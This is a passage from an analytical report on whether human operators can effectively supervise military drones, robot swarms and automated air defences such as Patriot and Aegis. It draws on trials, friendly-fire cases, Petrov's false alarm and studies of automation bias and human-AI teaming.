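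The experiments also suggest that fan-out is not a sharp limit. According to Sycara and Lewis, each robot's performance declines gradually as the team grows, so adding a fifth drone may get a little more work from the group while each drone does its job slightly worse. That may be acceptable for a search, but it is harder to justify if targets are checked less well.

### Trials with separately directed machines

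In 2016 Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the company Qinetiq ran trials to find out how many systems an operator could actively handle at once. Operators coped with up to four or five, provided none needed concentrated attention. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of an operator watching video from four drones circling over areas of interest. Flying one of them by hand would leave no attention for the others.

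The ministry doesn't report how many operators took part or how often they missed something, so the trials support a rule of thumb more than a precise limit. The figure is consistent with British Army doctrine, which gives a commander no more than five subordinate groups, but it is higher than the two or three items the ministry says people can hold in memory when the items keep changing.

*Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, a US Naval Postgraduate School study, was less encouraging. It reports that five of six operators violated airspace limits when they managed more than one ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. Operators also misdiagnosed some errors, missed others, and left drones in airspace they had no clearance to use. There was also a collision.

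Operators managed more machines in a simulated search for disaster victims, but *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) reports that people who set waypoints for 12 robots were at or beyond their limits. The task probably explains much of the difference from the ScanEagle result. A ground robot that needs help can usually stop and wait, while a fixed-wing drone keeps flying. A ratio of operators to machines is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the task.

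Lee and colleagues then gave 24 robots to teams of two operators. In some teams each person had 12 robots, and in others both people shared all 24. Operators with their own robots searched slightly larger areas, though they found no more victims. This is weak evidence against the British plan to let operators draw on a shared pool of machines. Sharing helps when one person is overloaded and another is idle, but whoever takes over a robot may first have to work out where it is and what it was doing.

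Pilots who direct drones from a crewed aircraft face the same limits while also flying their own aircraft. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response* describes a simulator in which a pilot began with one drone and gradually received up to seven. The pilot assigned tasks on a screen, checked their order on a timeline, and sometimes used sensor images to identify a target as friendly or hostile. The researchers arranged the targets and waypoints on the map like the numbers on a clock face, so that the pilot did not have to memorise where they were. This makes sense in a study of where pilots look, but it also removes some of the work of a real mission, so the experiment does not show that a pilot could direct seven drones in combat.

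In the fan-out example, each drone takes 20 seconds of the operator's attention in every 80, or a quarter of their time. A pilot who spends half their time flying their own aircraft can direct two such drones instead of four, before allowing for any waiting. A second crew member could bring the number back to four, but the force would have to supply that extra person.

### Directing a swarm as one unit

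In a 2018 note, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that trials had shown operators could effectively control 80 or more drones if the swarm appeared to them as a single entity. This is the highest figure in the note, and the ministry cited a 2004 paper by Michael Lewis and colleagues as its source.

*Scaling-up Human Control for Large UAV Teams* (Lewis, Polvichai and colleagues, 2006), a later book chapter with the same title, discusses wide area search munitions, which are a cross between a drone and a munition. *Scaling up wide-area-search-munition teams* (Sycara and Scerri, 2009) describes the first of these, the low-cost autonomous attack system, as a small jet-powered weapon that could fly for up to 30 minutes and find vehicles with a laser sensor. This weapon appears to be the small munition, mentioned earlier, that the Pentagon tested but never fielded. The swarm of 80 was therefore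 almost certainly a simulation, and the task was probably to search for targets on the ground. The ministry's word "trials" makes the evidence sound closer to military practice than it was.

DARPA's OFFSET programme provides much better evidence because it used real robots. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the programme's final field exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The robots were small commercial drones and ground vehicles that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. They had to search the town for information, find a high-value target and secure it.

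One commander at a time directed the swarm from a nearby building. A virtual-reality headset showed the commander a model of the town, with the robots and everything they had found. Before each mission the team prepared a plan in several phases, which the commander started when conditions seemed right. The commander could also order a new task, such as surveying a building, and let software choose suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own routes. Adams told Oregon State University that nobody could drive that many vehicles individually, so commanders chose a play and adjusted it, as a quarterback does in American football.

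On the main days of data collection, the commander had roughly 80 to 90 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. Adams and colleagues report that commanders completed their missions, and they answer the question in their title with "Yes!" The researchers estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Of 12,181 estimates, 3.2 percent indicated overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours.

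The headline number is impressive, but it overstates the result. There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system over the previous four years. An ordinary soldier with a few weeks of training might do much worse. The researchers also could not measure visual workload because their eye tracker did not fit with the headset, so they used an average from a model of a different task. Since the commanders did most of their work by looking at a virtual town, the estimates may have missed the moments when they had too much to look at. Some of the data also came from a rainy day when the team worked indoors with an entirely simulated swarm.

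Identifying targets was also much easier than in war. DARPA represented civilians, enemies and explosives with printed tags that the robots' software could read and look up in a list, so no robot had to decide whether a person was carrying a rifle or a shovel. The exercise tested whether one person could organise a large search, but it didn't test their judgement of what the search found.

Other people also helped run the swarm. Some changed the drones' batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and others watched for safety problems. Someone also had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to reactivate drones that had been ruled out of action in the exercise. The two commanders worked together on the largest deployment, of 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles. Buildings sometimes interrupted the robots' signals, yet the system was designed for a commander with a fast,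 reliable link to the battlefield, which crews in Ukraine often lack.

DARPA's CODE programme tested a different way of coping with poor links. According to *GURU (2026)*, a November paper on automating critical operations, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. When the link is down, the commander has already set the goals and limits but directs none of the aircraft until contact returns. Adding aircraft then takes none of the commander's attention, so the ratio of aircraft to commanders doesn't show how many one person can direct. *GURU* proposes a similar division of work for future teams of aircraft. A person would set the mission and its limits, deal with exceptions and give authorisation, while the aircraft handled movement and coordination.

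### What a swarm commander gives up

How much attention a commander saves depends on the task. Sycara and Lewis classify tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. Drawing a search area on a map takes the same effort for five drones as for 500. Approving targets takes more effort with every drone, because each target needs its own judgment. If drones depend on one another and the operator has to coordinate them by hand, the effort can grow even faster. When two robots push opposite corners of a box, for example, correcting one means the other needs attention too.

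Suppose a commander uses a single order to send 80 drones to search a valley, and each drone reports a possible target every 20 minutes. Together they send 240 reports an hour, or one every 15 seconds. If a person needs 30 seconds to examine each report, two people must work without a break to keep up. One commander can therefore direct the search, but cannot also approve each attack.

The commander could save time by approving targets in groups, such as by making a single decision to attack a particular column of 20 tanks. Approving a whole type of target would save even more time, but under Directive 3000.09 it would turn the drones from semi-autonomous into autonomous weapons. A force trying to make its operators more efficient could therefore end up with weapons that select their own targets, without ever having debated that change.

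A swarm can also be hard to redirect. Some swarms have no central plan. Each robot follows simple rules for responding to its neighbours, and the swarm's behaviour emerges from those rules. Sycara and Lewis write that such behaviour is "baked in" when engineers design the system, so it is hard for people to influence later. A commander can easily send the whole swarm to another area, but may have no command for a situation the designers did not foresee. If one drone out of 80 approaches a school, an instruction to keep the group together may even hinder an attempt to turn that drone away.

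Sycara has also found that a swarm can sometimes perform better if its operator waits before giving a new command, an effect she calls "neglect benevolence". Robots that scatter may settle into a useful pattern if the operator doesn't step in to correct them. Waiting may be sensible during a search, but a commander who thinks the swarm is about to attack the wrong vehicle has to intervene immediately.

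People can improve a group's work without directing every member. In an experiment that Sycara and Lewis describe, 32 participants guided a simulated swarm that collected information from places that appeared at random. Some participants drew a box around several robots and gave them an instruction, while others placed markers that influenced any robot nearby. In open terrain, an algorithm written for the task outperformed both groups of participants. As the researchers added obstacles, walls and hallways, the participants who selected robots with a box began to do better than the algorithm.

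In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues found a similar pattern for vehicles that divided the work among themselves. Human guidance improved the team's performance by up to 50 percent, but did not significantly help with tasks that required precise, rapid calculation. Both results suggest that a person is useful for redirecting part of a group when the surroundings are complicated, and much less useful for adjusting each vehicle's path. Neither result shows that the same person would have time to judge every target.

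### How unreliable machines reduce the ratio

A high fan-out depends on machines that rarely need help. If the drones in the original example develop faults that halve their neglect time to 30 seconds, the formula gives a fan-out of 2.5, so one person can direct only two. If fixing the faults also takes longer than handling routine requests, and the average interaction rises to 30 seconds, directing two drones takes all of the operator's time.

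An operator who distrusts the drones can direct fewer of them, even when nothing fails. Suppose an operator who has seen a few errors checks each drone for an extra 5 seconds, twice during every minute it works alone. Each drone now takes 30 seconds of attention in every 80 instead of 20, and the operator can again direct only two. The UK Ministry of Defence, citing a 2003 study of drone operators' workload, warns that this problem grows with the number of machines per person. If the automation becomes less reliable, operators quickly lose trust in the whole system, which gives them more work.

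A small change in reliability can determine whether one commander can manage a large swarm. If each of 100 robots needs 20 seconds of help once an hour, the commander spends 33 minutes of every hour helping robots. If each needs help twice an hour, the commander has 67 minutes of work to do every hour and falls further behind.

A swarm commander can avoid this by ignoring some failures. The commander may reasonably abandon a $750 drone stuck on a roof, or let software send a replacement, as the OFFSET system did when batteries ran low. But this works only for failures that do no harm. If an armed drone has misidentified its target, somebody needs to notice and intervene, even if the rest of the swarm is working properly. Armed forces may therefore be able to assign each operator many more drones for search than for attack, even with the same aircraft and software.

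### The German NIMBUS study

Most of these trials used one or two kinds of machine, but a real operation may combine aircraft, boats and underwater robots, each with its own control station. *NIMBUS*, a study that the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE carried out for the Bundeswehr in 2024 and 2025, examines how one interface could cover them all without overloading the operator or weakening meaningful human control.

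The researchers surveyed 20 operators from the German Army and Air Force. They were neutral about their current control stations and wanted more automation, especially for navigation, as long as they could understand what it was doing. Under the resulting requirements, the system would automate most navigation, but a person would control the payload and its effects. Warnings about critical conditions would have to be both visible and audible. Operators would spend less attention on steering, but they would still have more decisions to make as the number of targets grew.

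For 2025, the institute developed a scenario about protecting C-Lion1, a communications cable under the Baltic Sea. A Heron surveillance drone looks for suspicious ships, while several uncrewed boats and a remotely operated underwater robot inspect the area for tampering. The operator follows all of them on a 27-inch touchscreen. To steer the underwater robot by hand, the operator puts on a mixed-reality headset, which still shows the map of the other vehicles on a floating panel.

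Fraunhofer FKIE built a demonstrator of this workstation but lists tests with operators and connections to real vehicles as possible next steps. *NIMBUS* provides a design and requirements, but no measured ratio of people to machines. Its survey included nobody from the Navy, although most of the vehicles in the scenario are at sea. Future tests should check what happens to the boats and the drone while the operator is steering an underwater vehicle, because the British trials suggest that an operator who concentrates on one machine will neglect the rest, even with a map of them in view.

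## Whether a person in the loop catches the machine's errors

Advocates of teaming want someone who can take over when software fails, and advocates of legal control want someone who can call off an unlawful attack. Both assume that the person will notice the machine's errors. To do that, an operator needs attention, evidence besides the machine's own output, and time to act on that evidence. Experiments and accidents suggest that operators often lack at least one of these, especially when the machine is nearly always right.

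### Why a good machine is hard to supervise

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) describes a laboratory experiment in which Linda Skitka and colleagues asked people to monitor a simulated flight. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than participants with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to point out, and they followed its bad advice even when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

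Trusting a reliable machine is usually sensible. If software is right 99 times in 100 and its operator would be right 90 times, an operator with no other information should follow the software. But operators who get used to following it may stop looking for other information, and then they cannot recognise the one time in 100 when it is wrong.

Attention also fades. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying radar operators for the Royal Air Force, had people watch a clock hand for an occasional double jump. Within half an hour they began to miss more of the jumps. An American general later described an air defence crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic," a remark quoted in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked for more than 35 years with Patriot,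 the Army's main air and missile defence system.

People who only watch a machine also lose practice at the task. Hawley writes that they are slower to detect a problem and resume control, because they first have to work out what is going on. Over time they may lose the skill itself. More automation can therefore require more training, since the operator must know both how to do the task and how the software does it.

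### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and identification is harder. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after firing Patriots at Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley warned against this reliance in an unpublished paper in 1992. The Army later reduced crews' training and experience.

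Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification-friend-or-foe signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in accordance with the rules for self-defence.

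The crew lacked almost everything that could have shown them the screen was wrong. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, which the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its software identified anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover models from around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. Iraq fired no such missiles, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

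A person was in the loop and approved the shot. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them, and their training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system."

After this, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

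According to the official findings summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all took the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each report made the others "increasingly confident". But the reports may have shared a cause. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks. If two batteries each misread one track in 100 for unrelated reasons, both will misread the same track only one time in 10,000. If the same interference misleads both, that rises to one in 100, and the second report adds no evidence.

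According to the official summary, the command centre ordered two missiles fired. But according to Hawley, the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found White's aircraft. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to shoot, and the officer unknowingly gave up the veto that the new safeguard had given him.

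The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and stopped at least eight. But two of the 11 targets Patriot engaged were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights, which made it very reliable by that measure. An operator who watched 100 flights a day would wait nearly seven months, on average, to see one such error.

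Smaller errors were common enough to worry people. In a CBS report, also held in the AI Incident Database, a reporter who was with a Patriot battery described false missile tracks, some of which were American aircraft. The software corrected itself only some of the time. The Defense Science Board noted that the main identification system had performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

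The Air Force first took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft but practically removed Patriot from the war, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. The Army later added oversight to the firing process, accepted that the system could be wrong, and taught crews to question its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not made training much longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. When operational tests departed from the script, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred.

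Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have helped much, because they would still have had very little time and information. The British inquiry thought that a crew with a better picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado. Both views suggest that an ordinary crew with another source of information would have done better than an expert crew with the same display and no more time.

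### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet bunker that checked satellite warnings of nuclear attack. The system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

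Petrov decided as he did partly because he believed that the United States would begin a war with a massive attack, not with five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also doubted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. Chatham House likewise attributes his intuition partly to his experience of a patchy warning system. The Patriot crew, by contrast, had learned to trust their machine, and their only other check, the identification signal, seemed to confirm what it showed.

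He also had more time. The satellites were meant to give Soviet leaders about 30 minutes to respond to an attack, compared with perhaps 15 from radar alone. And he chose not to report a real attack, though doing so would have been safer for him. In a BBC interview held by the National Security Archive, he said that if he had reported one, "nobody would have said a word against it."

The popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is doubtful. According to Chatham House, the alarm could have led to a preliminary command preparing the forces to receive a launch order. Several headquarters above his would still have had to assess the warning, and Soviet plans apparently called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded.

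The two cases show that a person with the authority to stop a machine may approve its error or catch it, but they don't show how often either happens. To find out whether people improve the result, researchers would have to count the errors that operators catch and miss, and the correct warnings that they accept and reject. Rejected warnings matter because Petrov's rule would have led him to dismiss a real attack by five missiles. No one knows what the other officers who served in that bunker would have done. Petrov's case is better evidence for giving operators a second sensor and an honest account of the machine's faults than for simply including a human operator.

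### When the person makes the error

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Altitude readings from the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. Investigators blamed stress and the crew's tendency to see what they expected. Ding blames the display more, because it did not indicate whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. Operators had to work that out during a battle by comparing readings taken at different times.

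The crew of another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, made a comparable mistake in the Red Sea in December 2024. They shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier, narrowly missed another and targeted a third. The crew of the lost jet survived. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over and did not know that the ship's friend-or-foe system had a fault. The jets appeared as unknown contacts, even though "multiple data points" should have identified them as friendly. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

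Unlike in the Tornado case, people, not the computer, identified the jets as hostile, and they had evidence against that conclusion. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the captain had lost track of the situation and his team could not help him recover. The U.S. Navy blamed too little joint training with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that colleagues did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. It also spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, so the equipment was evidently part of the problem.

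People also misidentify aircraft without much help from computers. In 1994, two American fighter pilots flew past a pair of US Army helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot both down, killing 26 people (Newdick, 2026, *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*). In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, whose crews all survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes this to Kuwaiti air defences, but a press report that the defence news site TWZ could not confirm says a fighter pilot shot them down. A fair test of human supervision therefore has to compare a human-machine team with both a person alone and a machine alone.

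### What the experiments measured

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied trust in military AI advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them change their answers after receiving advice. The researchers varied whether the advice came from a person or an AI system, and how well tested or competent they said the adviser was.

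People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. People's answers also depended on how hard the task was, how confident they were in themselves and how the adviser was described.

A short course on AI might therefore make sceptical recruits overconfident. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to learn about AI, so those who already knew more may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, not crews under attack. The experiment is better evidence about who tends to trust AI than about how often a trained crew would miss an error.

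*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, addressed the broader question of whether people and AI perform better together. It pooled 370 results from 106 earlier experiments that had each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, or 2.3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points. But it did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, or 6.4 points on the same test.

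People working with an AI usually did better than people alone, but they did not usually do better than the AI alone. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better to begin with. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. When looking for fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached only 69 percent. People apparently knew when to overrule the AI on the birds but not on the reviews.

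Most of these studies were about decisions, where combinations tended to do worse. They tended to do better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Humanwashing* that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but this goes further than the evidence. In the earlier chess illustration, once the software improved, its human partner made the team less accurate than the software alone, but the team still chose the right move about 95 times in 100, up from 86.

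Neither result can be applied directly to weapons. The experiments mostly measured average accuracy, and a person who lowers the average slightly but prevents an attack on a hospital may be well worth having. The meta-analysis covers research published up to mid-2023, before today's general-purpose models. These models make fewer errors on many tasks, but they can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer, which may make their errors harder to catch. Researchers could find out whether operators catch these errors by giving serving operators a mixture of right and wrong target identifications from a current model and counting how many of each they accept. No such experiment seems to be public as of early December 2026.

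### Training, displays and active work

Training can include the system's failures. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer make some errors in training checked its advice more thoroughly. But the researchers warned that this might not stop people from following wrong advice. The Army's experience with Patriot is consistent with that warning, because crews who had practised incidents like those of 2003 still had trouble in unfamiliar situations.

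Hawley wants crews to spend much more time on difficult cases and less on rote drills, which teach them to carry out a procedure without judging whether it fits. He admits that instructors find it hard to simulate the extreme situations in which human skill matters most. But a trainee who sees the machine fail in one exercise out of five may distrust it in a war where it fails once in thousands of tracks, and let real missiles through.

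Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments in which the AI explained its answers or stated its confidence and those in which it did not, although explanations are a popular remedy. An operator with one minute may not have time to read an explanation. The Vincennes crew needed something much simpler, an arrow showing whether the airliner was going up or down. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had used similar equipment in the Vietnam War, argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator while his company was designing Aegis in the 1970s.

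Ding thinks that designers make such mistakes because they consult operators too late. Jaffe told him that the Navy discussed the written requirements with the company in a single meeting of a few hours. Ding contrasts this with Kessel Run, a US Air Force software team that works closely with users. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the team's planning program began to fail because there were so many flights, and the team fixed it within 12 hours with advice from its users. This is only one operation, and the program scheduled aircraft instead of choosing targets, but consulting operators earlier costs little compared with losing a jet.

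Designers can also give operators something to do besides watch. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found in 1995 that people understood the situation better, and had less trouble taking over after a failure, if the automation had left them part of the task. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode has few "decision leverage points" at which the crew can influence an engagement without switching the automation off. The system could, for example, require an operator to identify a track before it shows the software's label. This would keep the person's judgement independent, but it takes seconds that a crew under heavy missile attack may not have. Hawley accepts a high degree of automation for such attacks.

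### Co-learning and handlers

Some researchers want the person and the machine to keep learning about each other. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a mathematical model of this. In it, the authority *U* that the operator gives to the AI changes at the rate

d*U*/d*t* = *k*₁*T* + *k*₂*S* − *k*₃*σ*,

where *T* is the operator's trust, *S* is how far the person and the AI share the same picture of the situation, *σ* is the uncertainty of the surroundings, and the *k*s are weights.

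They simulated an hour in which a person and an AI system plan an attack in a coastal city and weigh the expected harm to civilians. With their starting values, the rate is 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35, or 0.18. Authority therefore rises at first, although the surroundings are fairly uncertain. By this equation alone, authority would keep rising even at an uncertainty of 1 once trust passed about 0.56. That resembles the Army's mistake with Patriot, where trust was high and the airspace was confusing. (Other parts of the model can reduce authority, for instance when the operator is overloaded.)

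In the simulation, cooperation improved for about 30 minutes. Then trust collapsed, the operator abruptly withdrew authority, and the expected military advantage disappeared while the danger to civilians stayed high. Maathuis and Cools call the balance fragile. No soldiers took part, so the results reflect the simulation's assumptions rather than the behavior of real teams. Maathuis and Cools also cite an experiment in which people worked with robots in a simulated search and rescue. Co-learning exercises improved people's understanding of their robot partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

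Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that soldiers should treat opaque AI systems roughly as handlers treat working dogs. Handlers cannot inspect a dog's reasoning, but they learn how it behaves and remain responsible for what happens when they use it. Wood distinguishes trust in a system's performance from trust in its moral qualities. A weapon that reliably finds and hits vehicles may take no account of nearby civilians, so operators need to know exactly what they are trusting it to do.

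The comparison with dog handlers is useful because it makes familiarity with a particular system part of the job. But that conflicts with how armed forces work, since Patriot crews change jobs before they become experts and the White House is pressing agencies to adopt new models quickly. Unlike a dog, software can also behave differently after an overnight update, and the same flaw can appear in every copy. Its handlers would at least need to requalify after major updates. Wood's argument is philosophical, so trials would be needed to show whether people who think of themselves as handlers catch more errors.

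### Humanwashing

An organisation may also keep a person in the process mainly for appearances. Wilson and colleagues, writing about AI decisions in general, including those in healthcare and finance, call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. In their view, the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people but doesn't specify what the human sees, when they can intervene, or whether intervening changes anything.

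Law can encourage this. Some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so adding a person, however passive, may remove those rights. Similarly, under Directive 3000.09, a weapon can avoid senior review if an operator selects its targets, even an operator who always selects the target the software ranks first.

Wilson and colleagues also object to the word "loop", because most decision software has no circuit that returns to where it started. That criticism is weaker for weapons, since a crew flying a drone receives a picture, sends a command and sees the result. But it applies to software that recommends targets to a headquarters, where the staff may never learn whether a recommendation was right.

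Hawley made a similar criticism of air defence in 2017. US policy had long required "positive human control" of such systems but never clearly defined it, and he had heard officials claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He wrote that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

A low rate of intervention does not prove humanwashing. If the software is right 995 times in 1,000, a perfect operator will overrule it five times, and a careless one who overrules it five times at random will have the same intervention rate. An armed force could tell careful operators from careless ones by planting known errors in exercises. If operators caught 25 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 36 and 64 percent. The exercise should also count how many correct identifications they rejected.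 The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones, because operators will easily catch obvious errors, such as a tank labelled as a fishing boat.
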